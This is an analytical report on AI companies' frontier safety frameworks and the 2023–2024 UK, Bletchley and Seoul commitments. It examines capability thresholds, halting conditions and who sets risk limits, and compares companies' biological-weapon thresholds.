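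If a model triggered the warning tests before mitigations were ready, Google DeepMind would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second option is much weaker. Google DeepMind gave more precise warning tests as an example of an additional protocol, so it might respond to an alarming result by testing again and continuing to train. Either option had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, or was deployed at that level without appropriate safeguards. But Google DeepMind had not yet decided which of the several levels of security and deployment measures it described were appropriate for each critical level.

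It also named no person or committee to decide whether a model had reached a level or whether work must stop. The acknowledgements credit Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and others with leading the document's development, but give none of them a role in applying it. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says mitigation plans should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". The company aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, compared it with the two earlier company policies and with METR's list of components.

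The three companies did not put their biological thresholds in quite the same place.

| Company | Biological capability that triggers stronger rules | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (ASL-3) | Substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe | Have strong security before training and pass expert red-teaming before deployment |
| OpenAI ("high") | Helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | Harden security, and reduce the score to "medium" before deployment |
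| Google DeepMind (biosecurity levels) | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known threats, or an expert to develop novel and severe ones | Apply "appropriate" security and deployment measures |

Suppose a model helped trained biologists make a known weapon and did nothing else of concern. OpenAI would score it "medium" and could deploy it. The model would fall below both of Google DeepMind's levels. Anthropic's assessment would depend on how much that help raised the overall risk. None of the companies explained its threshold by stating what probability of an attack it would accept.

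### The UK's menu

The UK government brought these ideas together in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The document covers nine processes, six of which came from commitments that companies had made in July. The government listed another process, responsible capability scaling, first. This was its term for setting thresholds, mitigations and conditions for pausing before capabilities grow.

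The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of leading organisations and said nobody should read it as "government policy that must be enacted". It added that developers would be best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

The paper's proposals on thresholds are more demanding than that disclaimer suggests. A developer would state in advance what level of risk from a release would be unacceptable. The government's example was a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", which is no more precise than the companies' wording. But the paper also recommended that developers translate each threshold into specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Raman and colleagues recommended much the same in 2025.

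The government doubted that any fixed set of tests could detect every risk reliably. It suggested that developers also use expert forecasts, unexpected findings and information from other companies. It also suggested that they set thresholds low so that they would act early.

At each threshold, a developer would commit to specific mitigations and proceed only once they were in place. It would then assess the residual risk, since measures chosen in advance might prove too weak. The government let developers choose the standard for accepting the remaining risk, and gave "as low as reasonably practicable" as an example. By itself, that standard would allow a very large risk if nobody had a practicable way to reduce it.

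The required mitigations could differ by stage. The government recommended small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. Even possessing some models might be dangerous if the company could not prevent theft.

Developers should also "prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" if a model reached a threshold before the agreed mitigations were ready. Preparation might include warning customers that they could lose access. This is weaker than Anthropic's promise, since a company can prepare to pause and then decide not to.

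The government wanted a say in the thresholds. It described the risks as externalities, meaning effects of a company's activity on other people, so a company that chooses its own limit is partly choosing how much danger everyone else will face. The government therefore said developers should consult outsiders, including governments, when they set thresholds. They should also tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment, once they have applied mitigations and assessed the residual risk. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its policy in an emergency, and Google DeepMind was exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model met its warning tests. But none of the three companies' decision procedures gave a government a role in setting the thresholds.

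### The replies and the Bletchley summit

Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, had asked leading companies in September to publish their policies in all nine areas. Seven did so, according to the government's companion page, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023). They were the same seven that had signed the White House commitments in July. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names all of them except Inflection.

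Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* by summarizing the policy it had already adopted. It called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because they had to solve them to unlock more powerful models.

A company could answer the UK's request without having a threshold, because most of the nine areas concerned other things, such as security, research and labels for AI-generated content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both replied in October 2023, but OpenAI did not publish its framework until December, and Google DeepMind did not publish its own until May 2024. The press release said several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. Anthropic's policy was the clearest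 public example at that point, and the other companies may have been describing work in progress.

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, lists what those attending agreed. Developers and governments would ensure that frontier models were tested for safety before and after release. Companies would support independent evaluation of their next models, and countries would build their own capacity to evaluate models, depending on their circumstances. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, would lead a report on the state of the science.

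The statement mentions no agreed threshold, no promise to set one and no condition for halting development. The Bletchley summit extended the companies' July promises, mainly by involving outside testers, but did not settle what should happen after a bad test result.

Participants did discuss thresholds, at a roundtable that Donelan chaired. Her summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records continuing debate about how far, if at all, developers should scale capabilities. According to her summary, company policies were making progress but needed to evolve further, and this had to happen "in months, not years". The policies were also "just the baseline", and governments still needed to set standards and regulate. Participants in a separate roundtable, on losing control of AI, raised a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development. The summaries of these discussions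 were not binding. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller summit within six months. At that summit, in Seoul, companies did promise to set thresholds.

### Why thresholds arrived when they did

The link between thresholds and tests of dangerous capabilities is well documented. ARC Evals ran such tests before it proposed a rule for acting on the results, and Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's framework built on its research into evaluating critical capabilities. But better tests do not easily explain the change between July and September 2023, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, and OpenAI had then released it, before the White House announced its commitments.

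The tests were not very good that autumn either. Alaga and Schuett knew of evaluations for power-seeking behaviour but of none for the ability to develop weapons, apart from the work of a red team that OpenAI had commissioned for GPT-4. Anthropic was still developing its evaluations for biological weapons and called them "fundamentally difficult". Testing seems to have mattered mainly because it raised the awkward question of what would happen if a company found the dangerous capabilities it was looking for.

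The UK did not start the process, but its influence is also documented. Anthropic adopted its policy more than five weeks before the UK paper appeared, and the government said it had drawn on practices some companies were already following. Still, Anthropic credited emerging policy proposals in the UK, EU and US, ARC Evals cited a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling, and Google DeepMind listed the UK paper among its sources.

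It is less clear whether the UK was already seeking a joint pledge on thresholds. The documents from autumn 2023 show that it wanted each company to publish a policy and improve it quickly. That it also planned collective promises is only a reasonable inference from what happened at Seoul. The idea that the Seoul summit hurried Google DeepMind along is also an inference. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss its framework at the summit the following week. The timing and the many parts of the framework left to fill in suggest that the summit hurried the company, but it did not explain the timing.

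Anthropic told the UK that it hoped other companies would copy its approach, and OpenAI encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt approaches similar to its own. The *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) presented OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk to a US Senate forum twelve days before the company published its framework. ARC Evals argued that companies' experience, and the staff who had gained it, would become "immensely valuable resources" for future rules.

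Companies may also have hoped to head off stricter laws, though this is an inference. They would have had an obvious interest in rules that resembled what they already did. But a company that sincerely wanted its competitors to face the same restrictions would have acted in much the same way, so the public record is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

There is some direct evidence of dissatisfaction with vague promises. ARC Evals wanted developers to move "from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments", and Anthropic's remark about "merely" committing to red-team suggests a similar view. But neither organisation presented the White House commitments as a failure. Anthropic said it continued to maintain them, and OpenAI described its framework as one more way of meeting them. Critics in July had complained mostly about enforcement. Frustration with the July pledges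 may have encouraged the new policies, but the documents show only a more general wish for precision.

The events fit a fairly simple explanation. People who tested models needed a rule for what to do about bad results, so they wrote one, and Anthropic adopted a version of it. The UK government then gave the idea an official name and gave other companies an occasion to respond. Commercial and political motives probably affected how strict each version was, but there is much less evidence about those motives.

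### The objection that developers choose their own limits

By October 2023, readers of the ARC Evals proposal worried that people would treat responsible scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation. They also worried that people would treat a promise to pause under certain conditions as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. The objection behind the first worry is that a developer with such a policy chooses how much danger to accept on behalf of people who have no say, and earns money from the models it decides are safe enough.

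Anthropic's 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the original policy as a commitment to measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2023 text defines how large a catastrophe has to be, but it sets no acceptable probability of one. It does set a strict condition for deploying an ASL-3 model, which is that expert red-teamers must find no practically important way to cause a catastrophe with it. However, Anthropic would arrange the red-teaming and judge the results, and its board could change the condition.

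ARC Evals agreed with much of the objection. It revised its proposal on 26 October in response to readers, and the revised text says of the policies, "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and thought outsiders would probably demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves. It described the policies as a first step that companies concerned about safety could take on their own. It reported that its staff disagreed about whether an immediate pause would be better.

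This answers the charge that ARC Evals wanted companies to regulate themselves permanently, but until a legislature sets a limit, the developer's own limit is the only one. A government that finds the policy reassuring may also feel less urgency about passing a law. ARC Evals thought the opposite was more likely, because companies' experience would make good regulation easier to write. Neither effect could be measured in 2023.

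Publishing thresholds allowed outsiders to argue about them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said the framework exceeded his expectations, but he found it vague in several places and thought its "critical" thresholds were too high. He also thought it relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, approved of deciding in advance how deployment would depend on test results, and also hoped that OpenAI would lower its thresholds. OpenAI had no obligation to accept these criticisms, since its leadership decided on any changes to the framework and only the board could overrule those decisions.

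## What the Seoul commitments required in May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already published policies with capability thresholds. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, due in France in early 2025. Each company would state in its framework which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model posed them.

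Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists the others by country: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Every signatory had already joined the White House commitments except xAI and those from outside North America.

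More companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories in all, including two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

The introduction to the Seoul commitments lists most of the 2023 White House promises, such as red-teaming and protecting unreleased model weights, as "current best practices". The Seoul commitments therefore added thresholds to what companies had already promised.

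### Paragraphs I to V

The promises about thresholds are in the first five of eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA reproduces in full.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They must do this before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the context in which they develop and deploy it, how well their mitigations work, and foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, as appropriate.

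The looser rule for training matters because the companies also promised to limit development. A company that does not test a model during training may not discover that it exceeds a threshold until the model is finished. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies disclose more before a large training run. They could tell the public or their governments what capabilities they expect, whether the model will approach any threshold, and how they will watch for surprises during training.

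In paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must also assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so.

A footnote lets companies define a threshold using a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment, other relevant factors, or some combination of these. The earlier hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and the promise about "substantial help" to a novice would both qualify. A company could also consider it intolerable to deploy a biologically capable model if expert testers could get past its refusals within a week. Another might accept a model that runs only on its own servers but not the same model with published weights.

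The footnote also states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A promise to avoid "unreasonable" risks, like the one in the Hiroshima code, would not meet this requirement. But the footnote does not specify who must be able to make the assessment. The UK government's October 2023 paper had recommended setting thresholds so that observers with the same information would agree on whether one had been breached. Under the Seoul wording, a company could arguably use a threshold that only its own staff could check, using unpublished tests.

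Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will identify and implement mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. Its examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Neither offers much protection once a company publishes its weights, because anyone can download them and cheaply retrain the model. Some signatories published weights. In the UK government's press release on the commitments, the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models, and Meta's president of global affairs praised open access to Llama 3. The commitments contain no separate rule for such models, so their developers would have to show that the risk was below the threshold even after publication, or keep the weights private.

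Paragraph IV requires companies to set out the processes they will follow if a model's risks "meet or exceed" a threshold. Under these processes, companies continue development and deployment only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the threshold. If mitigations cannot keep the risks below it, companies must halt development and deployment.

This works well for a risk threshold, because a company can compare the residual risk with the limit. It works less well for a capability threshold, because safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests do not remove its ability to fulfil them, so the model usually remains over the threshold. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies handle this by letting a model go ahead if it is below the capability threshold or if they have adequate safety measures in place. The decision then depends on what the company considers "adequate",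 a word that paragraph II uses but does not define.

In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, including better ways to define thresholds and test mitigations. They also promise to monitor whether mitigations are still adequate and to find more if needed to keep risks below the thresholds. This should cover problems that appear after release. If users found a reliable way around a model's refusals six months after launch, the company would have to look for further safeguards. The commitments do not explicitly require it to withdraw the model in the meantime.

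### The halting commitment word by word

The halting commitment is the last sentence of paragraph IV. If mitigations "cannot be applied" to bring a model's risks under the company's thresholds, the company promises that, "in the extreme", it will not "develop or deploy" the model "at all".

The phrase "in the extreme" could mean that a company halts only as a last resort, after looking for better safeguards, or only when a risk is extraordinary. The last-resort reading makes more sense because the thresholds already mark the risks that a company calls intolerable. If a risk also had to be extraordinary, a company could exceed its own threshold and carry on. The narrower reading is still possible, though, and the UK press release refers to "the most extreme circumstances".

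The words "develop or deploy" make the promise broader than a promise not to release a dangerous model. A model can cause harm before release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts in ways its developer cannot control. The next day, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan mentioned only release, describing the companies' task as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

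A company may still be able to develop a model that it cannot deploy. A model with no outside users creates less risk of misuse, so its residual risk could be below a threshold before release and above it afterward. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which let the company keep developing a "high" risk model but not deploy it, is therefore probably compatible with the Seoul wording. However, the commitments do not define "deploy", so a company that had finished training a model and used it only internally might argue that it was neither developing nor deploying it.

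Despite the words "at all", the commitment allows a limited release, such as one to vetted customers only, if that would bring the risk below the threshold. Restricting access is itself a mitigation, so the condition for a halt would not be met.

**"If they assess"** comes from the preceding sentence, on residual risk. The company must judge that the risk is low enough, and it may use any method. The earlier hypothetical model passes if the company relies on its best guess, but fails if it uses the upper end of its range. A company whose honest estimate turned out to be badly wrong would not have broken its promise.

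Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable all along, but also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk.

The same sentence requires companies only to assess that residual risks "would stay below" the thresholds. A company might therefore continue training because it expects its safeguards to be ready in time. The word "below" is stricter, since a residual risk exactly at the limit would be too high under paragraph IV, which applies to risks that "meet or exceed" a threshold.

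"Cannot be applied" is a demanding condition for a halt. A company that has not yet found adequate safeguards may believe it will find them next month. It may also be unclear whether a company "cannot" apply a safeguard that would double the cost of running the model or make it much less useful. Read alone, the sentence would let a company continue for as long as it could hope for a solution. The requirement about residual risk largely prevents this, because a company without adequate safeguards must at least be able to conclude that the risk would stay below the threshold.

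The commitments do not specify how long a halt lasts or who can end it. A company could resume once it had better mitigations, or once it had raised its threshold and published its reasons.

The halting commitment would put preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy at a company that had chosen a strict threshold and assessed its models honestly, but the wording cannot ensure that a company does either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* therefore overstates the commitment's effect when it calls it "a strong pre-commitment" that ensures this priority.

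The companies promised to follow a rule when deciding whether to continue building or selling a model. Some reporters called this promise a "kill switch". *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) used the term for a policy of halting development when a model passes a risk threshold, and SecurityWeek reported that companies would have to "hit the kill switch" if they could not mitigate intolerable risks. The phrase suggests a device for turning off a running system, but the commitments don't require companies to be able to shut down every copy of a model.

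### Who sets the threshold

Each company sets its own thresholds. Under paragraph II, it should define them "with input from trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

The commitments require only input on thresholds, not approval, so a company could ask its government for advice, reject all of it and still comply. It could also decide that asking was not appropriate, since the commitments do not specify who makes that judgement. They also do not define "trusted actors", so a company might consult an academic, an industry body or a firm that it pays. People outside a company's home country have even less influence. The British government helped to announce the commitments, but the American signatories had no specific duty to consult it about thresholds.

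The wording of paragraph II may have hidden the fact that companies would set their own thresholds. It refers to risks that "would be deemed intolerable" without identifying who would deem them so. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* specified that each company would outline the thresholds at which risks would be deemed "by it" to be intolerable. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) also stated clearly that the companies had to define the thresholds themselves.

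The companies had agreed only to have thresholds ready by the French summit, but other reports gave a different impression. A heading in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* read "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", and the article referred to "agreed-upon thresholds" that companies would define in coordination with governments and others. Sloan wrote that participants would have formal definitions of the risk benchmarks "that would require regulatory action" by the French summit. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* attributed the task to governments.

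The confusion was understandable because on 22 May, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers agreed to work on thresholds of their own. Donelan said companies would set the thresholds for release, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A reader who saw only one headline could easily have thought that the governments' work would produce the companies' limits. The governments' work had produced no common limit by January 2026, when *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

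Paragraph II gives governments one possible way to influence the limits, because it says thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which a company's home government is a party. Existing treaties are of limited help. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a class of weapons but has no figure for how far an AI model may raise the chance that someone will make one. If governments later agreed on such a figure, signatory companies based in those countries would be expected to follow it. But China took part in the summit without signing the ministers' statement, so an agreement among the ministers who signed would not obviously apply to the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

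### Two companies with different limits

Suppose two companies have each built the model in the earlier hypothetical, with the same safeguards. They agree on every estimate, including a residual risk of 0.5 in 10,000 a year, but Company A's limit is 1 in 10,000 and Company B's is 0.1 in 10,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk before safeguards | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
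| Residual risk | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Company's limit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| Share of the added risk that safeguards must remove | More than 50% | More than 95% |
| Result | Proceeds | Halts unless it finds better safeguards |

Company B's residual risk is five times its limit, so it must stop unless it can find safeguards that remove more than 95% of the added risk. Both companies have kept the Seoul commitments.

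A third company with a limit of 3 in 10,000 could release the same model with no safeguards against this risk, because even the unmitigated risk of 2 in 10,000 would be below its threshold. The company would have to explain how it chose that limit and give examples of risks it would not accept. Trusted actors might object, but paragraph II sets no maximum for a company's threshold.

If Company A releases an equally dangerous model, the yearly chance of an attack still rises by 0.5 in 10,000 despite Company B's caution, and Company B loses customers to a competitor that accepted more risk. This is why Yi Zeng, the director of a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, said in the UK press release that thresholds "need to be interoperable". The commitments do not require companies to make their thresholds compatible, or even to express them in the same units.

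Older industries usually do not let each company choose its own risk limit. The UK's nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to every plant, and Koessler and colleagues report that only risks below 1 in a million count as "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, and an airline cannot set a looser limit because it tolerates more risk. These figures do not show where the limit for an AI-assisted attack should be, since they concern different harms and rest on much better data.

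The AI example is hypothetical because AI companies had not stated a maximum acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still called on OpenAI to state one for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

### Other choices left to the companies, and what they must explain

The commitments do not list which risks count as severe, so companies choose those too, and it is not clear that the signatories had the same risks in mind. In the UK press release, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, spoke of "red lines" where development would become unacceptably dangerous to public safety. In the same document, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop among the most pressing concerns, and wanted to prioritise the risks "most likely to create problems". That approach is sensible for everyday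 harms, but a company that followed it strictly might never set a threshold for a rare catastrophe.

The definition of frontier AI also leaves companies some choice. It refers to "the most advanced models", whereas an earlier UK definition said "today's most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues infer from the change that the frontier moves as models improve. A company a year behind the leaders could therefore argue that its new model is out of scope, even if that model is considerably more dangerous than anything available when the company signed.

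According to the introduction, companies' approaches to the commitments "may evolve" because the science is developing, and companies will publish any changes with their reasons. This is reasonable in a field where tests can become obsolete within months. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was particularly glad about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But the same provision allows a company to raise a threshold just before a model reaches it. The provision covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the halting commitment in paragraph IV, so a company might claim the right to change even that commitment. It would have to publish the change, but not in advance.

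Paragraph VII requires public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted this limit on the day of the announcement. Companies should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Belfield emphasises that commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information, because a company has to weigh it against the benefit to society. However, the company makes that judgement itself, so it could publish a complete framework and then withhold the test results that would show whether it had followed it.

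No one enforces the commitments, which name no auditor, regulator or penalty. In paragraph VI, companies promise to assign internal roles and resources. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their models and check that they follow their frameworks. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by stating that no outsiders are involved.

Two duties in paragraph II make careless or evasive thresholds harder to defend. Companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds and give "specific examples" of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

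The duty to explain would help readers assess a threshold that relies on the phrase "substantial help". If a company had derived the phrase from risk estimates, it would have to describe at least some of its reasoning, which experts could then dispute. If it had chosen the phrase by instinct, it would have to admit this, invent a justification or ignore the duty, and any of these would also tell readers something about the threshold.

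Examples make it harder for a company to reinterpret vague words such as "substantial". A company might write that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it could guide someone with no laboratory training through every step of growing and spreading a dangerous virus. If independent testers later find that its new model can do this, the company will struggle to claim that the help is not "substantial". If the company's only example were instead a model that could build and release a pandemic virus by itself, it would have ruled out very little.

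The text uses "should" for both duties but lists the duty to set thresholds under "They will". No one would penalise a company for a poor explanation, but critics could compare its framework with the text it had signed.

### Reactions in May 2024

Supporters mainly welcomed the promise to halt and the prospect of public standards. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher leading the international report on AI safety, praised the companies' commitment to stop work on models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the commitments "a crucial and historic step forward". He expected them to help create shared standards faster and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Barnes thought international agreement on red lines was vital and was excited that many parties had agreed to set them.

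All three statements appeared in the UK government's press release, which was unlikely to quote anyone who thought the agreement worthless. The release also included praise from officers of many of the companies that had just signed. But ControlAI, a campaign group that wanted binding law, also found the commitments "broadly good" in *Seoul's global AI summit* (2024), with "no particular measure sticking out for being missing or especially weak". ControlAI objected to their legal status. It wanted governments to assess the companies' thresholds, tell companies when those thresholds were insufficient, and pass laws so that companies could not back out.

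Supporters were arguably right about the content. Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments require a company that releases a model after an alarming test result to show that the result is within a limit it published beforehand. The agreement also extended this expectation to thirteen companies that had no such policy, including one from China. Garfinkel's hope that the public could judge companies was plausible if their thresholds were clear enough.

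Critics were more concerned about who would decide. Fran Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is safe and then choose voluntarily what to do about it. Jackson reported that she wanted institutions that could "draw the line from the perspective of the people affected". Stricter wording would not have resolved her objection, because even if every signatory had adopted Company B's limit, the companies would still have chosen how much danger other people should face.

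Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, did not see "any mention of consequences" and said aligning incentives was extremely important. Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project told The Washington Times (2024) that voluntary pledges were "not going to solve a problem as enormous as this one", though he was talking mostly about competition between democracies and authoritarian governments. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop called the agreement "a classic case of empty promises", according to Infosecurity Magazine, and complained about vague principles such as "secure, trustworthy, ethical". His complaint fairly describes some of the introduction, but paragraphs II and IV are considerably more specific than anything the same companies had promised governments in 2023.

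The two groups disagreed less than their tone suggests. Bengio said that the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Few independent supporters claimed that voluntary thresholds would be enough, but they thought that getting companies to write down their limits was a useful step towards law. Bennett thought that someone other than the companies had to set the limits, and that a company's published framework was a poor substitute for an institution with the authority to do so.

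The critics also had some evidence of how companies treat voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had yet to do so. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

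## The thresholds companies published after Seoul

By early 2026, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. Six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that the main comparisons do not count. Most of the twelve frameworks describe the model capabilities that would require the company to strengthen its safeguards. None states what probability of catastrophe the company would accept.

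### Who published, and when

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Around that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories, contained eleven frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before Seoul. The other eight came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, though xAI had released only a draft, which it replaced in August. METR counted twelve frameworks in a March 2025 report, including one from NVIDIA, which was apparently late.

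The six companies with no framework on a later version of METR's list were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They include all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, names the same six in a revision made after February 2026.

The counts of twelve and six leave out two of the twenty companies, IBM and Samsung. In March 2025, METR noted in a footnote that both had published "similar documents", but it excluded them from its total because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Including both could also be reasonable, and would bring the total to fourteen.

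The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reported on 19 February that only six of the sixteen original signatories had fulfilled every component of the pledge. METR's count was higher, at ten, because it required only that a company had released a framework for managing severe risks. Meta and xAI, for example, count as having published on METR's list but fell short in The Midas Project's assessment. The Midas Project gave six companies an F. Its announcement does not name them, but six is also the number of original signatories without a framework on METR's list, if IBM and Samsung are included. No company scored higher than Anthropic's B-, because The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all of them.

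### Five thresholds for biological weapons

Amazon, Microsoft and G42 define their biological weapons thresholds by a capability, Meta by attack scenarios, and xAI by a test score. The wording in the table comes from the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison, and most details about who decides come from SaferAI.

| Company | What testers must observe | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
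| Amazon | Instruction that gives "material uplift" over public tools and lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | The testing team, which reports to senior executives and legal counsel | Add safeguards, test again, and do not deploy until they are adequate |
| Microsoft ("high") | "Meaningful uplift" to an expert with a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one | Designated senior executives | Reduce the risk to "medium", or pause development and deployment |
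| G42 | Help that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or that makes novel weapons much more damaging | The company, with oversight from a board of four of its officers | Apply set safeguards, or restrict deployment and, if security is inadequate, pause development |
| Meta ("critical") | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed attack scenario | Company leaders | Pause and investigate, then stop development if no adequate mitigation exists |
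| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | xAI, under a loosely described procedure | The model fails xAI's condition for deployment |

Small differences in wording can change whether a model reaches a threshold. A model that can guide someone with one introductory biology course through making a known weapon, but cannot help them release it, would reach G42's threshold, which covers developing a weapon. It would not reach Amazon's, which requires that the person also be able to deploy the weapon. Microsoft's "high" level similarly requires help to "develop and deliver" a known threat. Anthropic has used both kinds of wording. The version of its threshold that the Frontier Model Forum reproduced in May 2025 covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the version METR quoted in December covers helping people to create or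 obtain them "and deploy" them.

Amazon compares the help a model gives with whatever else is publicly available. If a competitor released a dangerous model, an equally dangerous Amazon model might then provide no "material uplift". OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used those available in 2023. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline year may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and it calls the choice of baseline an open question.

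Microsoft reveals more than Amazon about the risk it would accept. It promises to reduce a model's risk to "medium" before deployment, and it defines a medium-risk model as one that gives someone with a relevant doctorate "some assistance" in developing a known threat. Critics can therefore see what kind of help Microsoft would allow and object to it, though Microsoft does not estimate how often such help would lead to an attack.

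If G42's model scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This saves a smaller developer some expensive testing. But a model with mediocre general scores could still be unusually good at biology, so the reliability of the presumption depends on which benchmarks G42 chooses.

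### Meta's scenarios and xAI's score

Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. For each outcome, it lists threat scenarios. In one, small groups of such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta rates a model "critical" if it would uniquely make a scenario possible, and "high" risk if it significantly helps with the scenario but does not make it possible. Meta will not release a "high" risk model until mitigations lower the risk to "moderate".

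Reaching the critical level pauses development, but does not necessarily end it:

1. Meta applies mitigations to reduce the risk as far as it can.
2. It investigates whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe.
3. If it finds another barrier, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again, which may put the model in a lower category.
4. If it finds no other barrier, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has adequate ones.

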